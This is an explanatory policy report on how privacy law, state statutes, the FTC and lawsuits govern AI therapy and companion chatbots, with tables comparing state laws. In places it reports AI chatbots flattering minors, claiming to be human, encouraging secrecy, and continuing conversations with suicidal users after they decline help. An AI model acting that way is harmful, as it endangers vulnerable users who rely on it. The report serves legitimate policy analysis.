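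Users' information will move to the buyer with the platform, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. The court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8. Character.AI expects to close the deal around December 31.

Character.AI disputes that the deal is a sale to a data buyer. It says Smirks and Pangs will keep the platform running so people can continue to use their accounts, characters and chat histories. That is a fair point, because some users would be upset to lose years of conversations, but it is not a reason to give the buyer the chats of people who left long ago. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in. The buyer could ask users for permission when they next log in and delete the chats of anyone who does not respond within a few months.

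Excluding minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands, but the sale may still include many chats written by children. A user who told a therapist character about suicidal thoughts at 16 and is now 19 has an adult account. So does a 14-year-old who entered a false birthday. The attorneys general objected to the sale of chats that people wrote as minors, which covers more than the accounts minors hold today. The sale also includes the AI models, and removing an account does not remove what a model has already learned from that account's chats.

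Another bankruptcy suggests that stronger terms are possible. When the genetic testing company 23andMe sold its customers' DNA data for $305 million in 2025, the winning bidders agreed to new limits on how they could use it, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025). Character.AI said that Smirks and Pangs was committed to high privacy standards. A court order listing the limits would protect users better than that assurance, because the states could ask the court to enforce it.

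### Can a company monitor conversations and keep them private?

Companies flag users to protect them, but each flag, like the risk scores in the Character.AI sale, is another sensitive record that a hacker could steal or a buyer could acquire. Without any monitoring, though, a maker might never learn that its chatbot had missed someone's suicidal thoughts. Consent, de-identification and automated review can each reduce this conflict between privacy and safety, but none removes it.

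#### Asking for consent

Marlow's maker could ask patients whether clinicians may read their conversations to check for mistakes. To make the choice meaningful, it should ask this separately from whether it may train on the conversations or sell them, and patients who refuse should still get treatment.

But patients with the most sensitive conversations may be the most likely to refuse review. If patients allowed review of 80 percent of ordinary conversations but only half of those involving a suicidal crisis, reviewers could not see 500 of Marlow's 1,000 monthly crises. Crises would also seem about 40 percent rarer in the reviewers' samples than they are.

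HIPAA lets a health provider review its own records to improve quality without asking each patient. Not having to ask makes the sample more complete, but patients may not know that someone else could read what they write to the chatbot. A hospital should tell them before the first conversation, even if the law would allow a vaguer notice.

#### Removing names and other details

HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify information. A company can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and most dates, as long as it doesn't know that the remaining information could identify someone. Alternatively, an expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small.

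These methods are easier to apply to a table of test results than to months of conversation. A patient who sent Marlow 30 messages a day for 12 weeks would send 2,520 messages. If one in 20 contained an identifying detail and software removed 99 percent of those details, about one of the 126 would remain on average, and there would be a 72 percent chance that at least one did.

Removing every name may not be enough to hide a patient's identity. A patient might mention that she is the only midwife on an island and that her brother died in a ferry accident. Anyone from the island would know who she was. Saubestre similarly warned that several months of detailed chats on Character.AI can identify people even without their names.

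De-identification also makes it harder to help a patient in danger, because a reviewer who notices the danger cannot call her without knowing who she is. The company could replace her name with a code and let only a small emergency team match the code to her name, but the text would still count as identifiable when held by that company.

#### Letting software read first

Automated review, in which software checks every conversation and people read only the ones it flags, can still expose many harmless conversations through false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged 2 percent of Marlow's ordinary conversations, clinicians would see about 20,000 of them a month, ten times as many as in a random sample of 2,000.

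The company could limit how much of a conversation clinicians see by having the software send them a few relevant messages instead of the whole thing. A clinician could ask for more if the excerpt was unclear, and the system could record each request so an auditor could check for unnecessary reading. This would work well for a direct statement about suicide but less well for warning signs spread over several weeks, since a short excerpt might leave out a patient's earlier remark about giving away her dog.

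Running the detector on the patient's phone would keep harmless conversations away from the company. But the International Center for Law & Economics notes that once the phone sends a flagged message for human review, a court may again be able to obtain it.

#### How long to keep the conversations

Quickly deleting conversations protects patients from hackers, buyers and lawyers, but it can also destroy the evidence of a failure. Suppose Marlow's maker deleted chats after 30 days, and a patient's sister wrote two months after the patient's suicide attempt. The maker would still have to investigate the event for the FDA, but nobody could find out what the chatbot had said.

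The maker could instead keep an encrypted archive of conversations for a year or two and open it only for a complaint, a safety investigation or a patient's request. It could also promise never to use the archive for training and to delete it if the business is sold. These limits would remove most of the temptation to use the archive commercially, but a court could still order the maker to open it.

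## How far do state laws, consumer protection and lawsuits fill the gaps?

A wellness app or companion bot with no FDA obligations may still break a state law. Legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Some existing laws prohibit AI therapy, while Utah allows it under certain conditions. A larger group of states regulates companion bots regardless of what people use them for.

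### What the first state laws require

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, prohibits companies from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapy includes any service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. This is broader than the federal definition of a device because it also covers services for people who want to improve their mental health but have no disorder. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and records, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions.

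The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits companies from suggesting that their AI can provide professional mental health care, or programming it to call itself a therapist. It also prohibits them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers generative chatbots that hold therapy-like conversations, if the maker says they can help with a mental health condition or a reasonable person would believe they can. A company therefore cannot avoid the Utah law simply by making no medical claims, as it often can with FDA regulation.

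California and New York regulate companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) is narrower, covering only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters.

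| State | Products covered | Main duties | Main exemptions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Therapy offered to the public, including by AI | A licensed professional must conduct it | Peer support, religious counseling, and self-help material that does not purport to be therapy | $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | AI presented as, or specifically programmed for, professional mental health care | Do not offer it or make such claims | Self-help products that do not purport to offer professional care | $15,000 per violation |
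| Utah | Generative mental health chatbots | Disclose that the user is talking to AI; do not sell users' messages or use them to target advertising | Scripted exercises; tools that only connect users with a human therapist | $2,500 per violation |
| California | Companion chatbots | Keep and publish a crisis protocol; disclose AI if users could mistake it for a person; extra duties for known minors | Bots used only for customer service, productivity or similar tasks; some game bots and voice assistants | Private lawsuits for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
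| New York | AI companions | Detect suicidal expressions and refer users to crisis services; give notice at the start and every three hours | Customer service; systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help | $15,000 a day |

New York requires companies to make "reasonable efforts" to handle crises (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*), so a company could comply and still miss some.

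Utah's chapter does not require a crisis protocol. A companion provision, Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118*, gives makers a defense in certain professional licensing cases if they adopt and document a safety policy. The policy is optional, so the careless companies that most need one may never write it.

Penalties depend on how officials count violations. If a Utah company failed to tell 10,000 users that they were talking to an AI, the maximum fine could be $2,500 if officials count the product as one violation, or $25 million if they count each conversation. The chapter does not specify which method applies.

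These five laws seem to have led to few fines so far, if any. The laws have mainly affected companies' decisions. Shastri reported in 2025 that some therapy apps had blocked users in states with bans, while others changed nothing and waited for the law to become clearer.

### The laws of 2026

According to *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), Rhode Island copied the structure of the Illinois law in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version the same month. Tennessee's rule is much narrower and, since July 1, has barred companies from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and people can sue under the state's consumer protection act.

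Moen counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots, but includes only laws that the app maker's staff could read in an official source. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026), by Tobey, Carr and Atleson of the law firm DLA Piper, counts at least eight, adding Delaware and Maine.

They also found 12 states with companion bot laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require a notice that the user is talking to AI and a protocol for referring suicidal users to help. Their other requirements differ. Connecticut prohibits offering a companion bot to minors if it could foreseeably provide mental health services, with narrow exceptions. Oregon requires companies to use clinical expertise to decide what the bot does when someone remains suicidal after receiving a crisis number.

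#### Adam's Law in California

California went furthest on testing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, in September 2026 with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. It must also submit to independent audits. The state attorney general can demand an audit report for cause but must keep it confidential (legislative digest published by CalMatters, 2026).

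The bill's sponsors say in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* that companies will also have to tell a parent about a credible threat of imminent self-harm and set up an incident reporting mechanism that the attorney general oversees. For chatbots that are not devices, this mechanism could become the closest equivalent to the FDA's injury reports, although the law is about children.

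According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill overly prescriptive, and the American Innovators Network objected to its cost for startups. The cost is a fair concern, but a company that cannot afford to test how its chatbot responds to suicidal young teenagers probably should not offer it to that age group.

#### New York's limits on memory and emotion

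*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that New York enacted a ban in October on a dozen "unsafe" features in chatbots that talk with minors. The ban takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which matches Levy's description, covers nearly any generative chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, so it would apply to ChatGPT as well as companion bots. The attorney general could seek up to $25,000 per violation.

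Several of the banned features are plausible causes of harm, including flattery, claims to be human and encouragement to keep secrets. But two of the bans could interfere with safety, because they stop a chatbot from asking unprompted questions about a minor's emotions and from using information about the minor's mental health from an earlier session. If a 15-year-old wrote about wanting to die on Monday and mentioned giving away her guitar on Tuesday, a good counselor would connect the two and ask her about it. The bill's text has no clear exception that would let a chatbot do the same, though the attorney general can write rules and might add one.

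### Three products in two states

Illinois and California, for example, can treat the same product very differently. The entries below are interpretations of the statutes, because courts have not settled most of these questions.

| Product | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant that a user asks for therapy | Probably allowed if its maker never offers therapy | Probably a companion chatbot if it remembers users and talks about personal matters, so it needs a crisis protocol |
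| Companion bot with a "therapist" persona | Probably prohibited if the company presents the persona as therapy; less clear if a user created it | Allowed with a crisis protocol, but a separate law bars AI from posing as a licensed health professional |
| Generative wellness app for stress | Unclear, because it may be exempt self-help material or a service to "improve" mental health | Probably covered if it can sustain a relationship with the user |

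Before California's chatbot bill passed, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the bill could cover a business chatbot if people could also use it for companionship. The bill's test is what the product can do, which is the approach that critics of the FDA's intended-use test have asked for.

People in Illinois can still ask a general assistant for therapy. The state's therapy act does not require that assistant to recognize a crisis, and Illinois is not among the 12 states with companion bot laws. Yet the act would clearly apply to Marlow, the imaginary depression chatbot, because its maker openly offers treatment. Even with a successful trial, FDA authorization and a prescribing psychiatrist, Marlow would be illegal unless federal law overrode the ban. An act meant to protect patients from untested therapy would then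 block Marlow after it had been tested, while the untested general assistant stayed available.

The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* similarly argues that Nevada's law could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. The FDA has not yet found any generative product safe and effective, so this drawback of the bans will remain mostly hypothetical until it authorizes one. A later bill in the Illinois General Assembly would at least create a limited exemption for clinical research.

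The crisis referral that users get under California's law may add little, because leading chatbots already recommend outside help almost every time a user first discloses suicidal thoughts. They tend to fail later, after the user declines help, or when the warning signs are indirect. A protocol that responds to explicit statements would miss many of those cases. Oregon's rule addresses what happens after a user declines help, but no state has an obvious answer to indirect warning signs.

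None of the five laws in the first table requires a company to show that its chatbot helps anyone. A wellness app in California can publish a crisis protocol and disclose that it is AI without helping its users.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can reach

The FTC can act against a chatbot company in any state for unfair or deceptive practices, whether or not the product is a medical device.

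The FTC opened its 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information for a study. It asked seven companies how they test for harm before and after release, profit from users' engagement, approve characters and enforce age limits. The answers could lead to a public report or enforcement cases.

A second investigation is more directly about possible violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency was examining whether Anthropic and OpenAI had broken consumer protection law, and that it wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The investigation may have little to do with therapy, since both companies have had other kinds of safety incident in 2026.

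To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that it mattered to their decisions. Health claims also need reliable scientific support. The FTC could easily challenge a wellness app that advertised itself as "clinically proven to relieve anxiety" without a good trial.

The FTC has already applied this reasoning to DoNotPay, which sold an AI product it called a robot lawyer. The agency alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the product's output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that its product could match a lawyer unless it had evidence. The FTC could make the same argument against a company that advertised a robot therapist.

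The FTC has a much weaker deception case against a company that doesn't promise therapy. If the maker of a general assistant says the product is not a therapist, the FTC would have to find another misleading claim, perhaps about safety testing or parental alerts. It would also struggle to hold a company responsible for a persona that a user wrote, although a bot that insists it is a licensed psychologist can mislead someone despite a disclaimer at the bottom of the screen.

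The FTC could instead call a design unfair. It would have to show that the design causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that users cannot reasonably avoid it, and that its benefits don't outweigh the harm. An unfairness case doesn't depend on advertising, so the FTC could bring one over a chatbot that rewards isolation or keeps a suicidal teenager talking. But the agency would need better evidence of causation than the surveys and usage counts now provide.

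The FTC also has limited power to make companies pay. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the FTC Act's basic ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed its main way of getting refunds for consumers in federal court. A first case against a chatbot company may therefore lead to an order governing its future conduct, with large penalties only if the company violates that order.

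State attorneys general often have stronger remedies under their own consumer laws. According to Levy, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. They did not need a chatbot statute to sue. If they win, these older, more general laws may change OpenAI's behavior more than any of the therapy bans.

### What families must prove in court

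Most lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots include product liability claims. A family may argue that the chatbot's design was defective, that its maker failed to warn of a danger, or both. In many states, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits and a reasonable alternative would have been safer.

The recent audits could help families show that a company could have used a safer design. In the SAFE-Teen tests, added instructions made the chatbots much safer overall, which suggests that such a design was available and cheap. But the instructions did not help with indirect signs of suicide risk, so a family whose child only hinted at suicide would need to identify another design that would have worked. Tests of 2026 models are also weak evidence of whether a company could have built a safer product in 2024.

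#### Is a chatbot a product, and are its words protected speech?

Product liability law developed for physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to ideas. In 1991, a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom guide liable under this law after readers ate poisonous mushrooms. Chatbot makers can argue that their software is a service and that its replies are ideas, like the text of the guide.

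Defendants can also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies, or at least the user's right to receive them. If a court agreed, it might have to treat a damages award as a penalty for speech.

The best-known ruling on both points came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI's maker and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and she allowed the product liability claims that concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it.

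That distinction works well for missing age checks or a missing cutoff after repeated talk of suicide, but it is much harder to apply to therapy, where the words are the product. A reply that encourages a depressed user to withdraw from friends could result from a training defect, or it could be an idea the user was free to reject. Families have good reason to focus on features such as memory, flattery and the lack of escalation, which they can describe without asking a court to judge an opinion.

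One trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and the companies never took the speech question to an appeals court in that case. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others on undisclosed terms. The settlements may have compensated the families sooner than a trial would have, but they set no precedent for other families and companies.

Chatbot makers might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content. This defense fits a forum that hosts a user's post better than a chatbot that writes its own replies. It would be stronger if the harmful words came from a character that another user created.

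#### Did the chatbot cause the death?

Causation may be the hardest issue. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act for which others are not liable, with exceptions such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent it. A family must usually show that the chatbot was a substantial cause of the death and that the company could have foreseen the danger.

OpenAI contested this in its November 2025 response to the Raine family. It wrote that Adam had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use. The number of referrals helps the company's defense, but a jury could also conclude from it that ChatGPT had detected the danger and continued the conversation.

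A California law, AB 316, also bars defendants from avoiding liability by claiming that the AI acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

Lawsuits can target general assistants and companion bots that neither the FDA nor the therapy bans cover, and they can force companies to hand over internal documents. But they start after someone has been hurt, take years and depend on the company being able to pay. Character.AI's bankruptcy, for example, would have automatically stopped most private suits against the company, leaving anyone without a settlement to compete with other creditors.

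### Could Washington override the states?

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Congress can override state laws by statute, and a federal agency can sometimes do so by rule if Congress has given it the power.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. It also told the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI to alter truthful output. The order asked Congress for a national framework that would override state AI laws, but it exempted child safety laws. That exemption would presumably protect much of Adam's Law, but it offers less protection to laws about adults in therapy.

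The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal move of this kind since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reports that the dispute has already led to litigation over Colorado's AI law.

#### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

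The freeze's effect on therapy chatbots would depend on how "development" is interpreted. A rule requiring chatbots to show a crisis number seems to concern their use, so it might survive. California's requirement to assess risks before releasing a new model is closer to development, so a company could plausibly argue that the freeze covered it.

The GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban companion bots for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials. The AI LEAD Act, introduced a month earlier, would define AI systems as products, which would settle one of the main disputes in the Garcia case, and would let people sue over defective ones in federal court.

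Congress had not enacted a federal law on AI therapy or companion chatbots by late October 2026, according to Moen. Any bill it does not pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will lapse. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the Democrats' midterm gains could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

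#### FDA authorization as an override

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act could override some state rules for chatbots that are medical devices. It bars states from imposing safety or effectiveness requirements on a device that differ from or add to the federal requirements for that device. In 1996, the Supreme Court allowed injury claims over a device cleared through 510(k) review, because that review imposed few requirements specific to the device. In 2008, it held that the Act blocked many injury claims over devices with premarket approval.

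A depression chatbot with a De Novo classification would fall between those cases. Its special controls would be specific federal requirements, so its maker could argue that they displace conflicting state rules and some lawsuits. Illinois could reply that it was regulating the practice of therapy, a traditional state responsibility, rather than the device. The outcome is uncertain. Makers of companion bots, wellness apps and general assistants that are not devices cannot make this argument, so device law leaves states free to regulate those products.

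### One national rule or many state rules?

The argument for a national rule is that a chatbot works the same way in every state, but its maker's legal duties vary. A large company can pay lawyers to track 12 companion bot laws, but a startup may not be able to, and its cheapest option may be to block users in the strictest states. Someone in rural Nevada could then lose a helpful app because of a law aimed at much worse products.

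State rules can also place conflicting demands on a product. Oregon, Colorado and Georgia require an escalation procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, so a company might have to keep track of a teenager's crisis across sessions. New York's new law, read literally, stops a chatbot from using what a minor disclosed about their mental health in an earlier session.

The case for state action is that states are already acting. They passed crisis rules while Congress debated whether to stop them, and California replaced its first protections for minors within a year of enacting them. States also license therapists, so they have experience deciding who may offer therapy. Differences between state laws could also give Congress better evidence for a national rule, if researchers could compare crisis outcomes in Oregon with those in states that require only a hotline number.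 But few of these laws make companies collect the data needed for that comparison. California will publish how many crisis referrals companies issue, starting with reports due from July 2027, but a count of referrals does not show whether anyone got help.

The argument for uniformity is strong for technical duties such as crisis detection, age checks and incident reports, where one good standard would serve users better than a dozen variations. It is a weak argument for a three-year pause on state laws without federal duties for chatbots, which would remove state requirements without replacing them. People who use general assistants for therapy would lose most of the specific protection they have. Congress could instead set a national minimum and let states exceed it, as it did with HIPAA. Companies would still face some variation, but federal law would require a working crisis protocol in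 every state.
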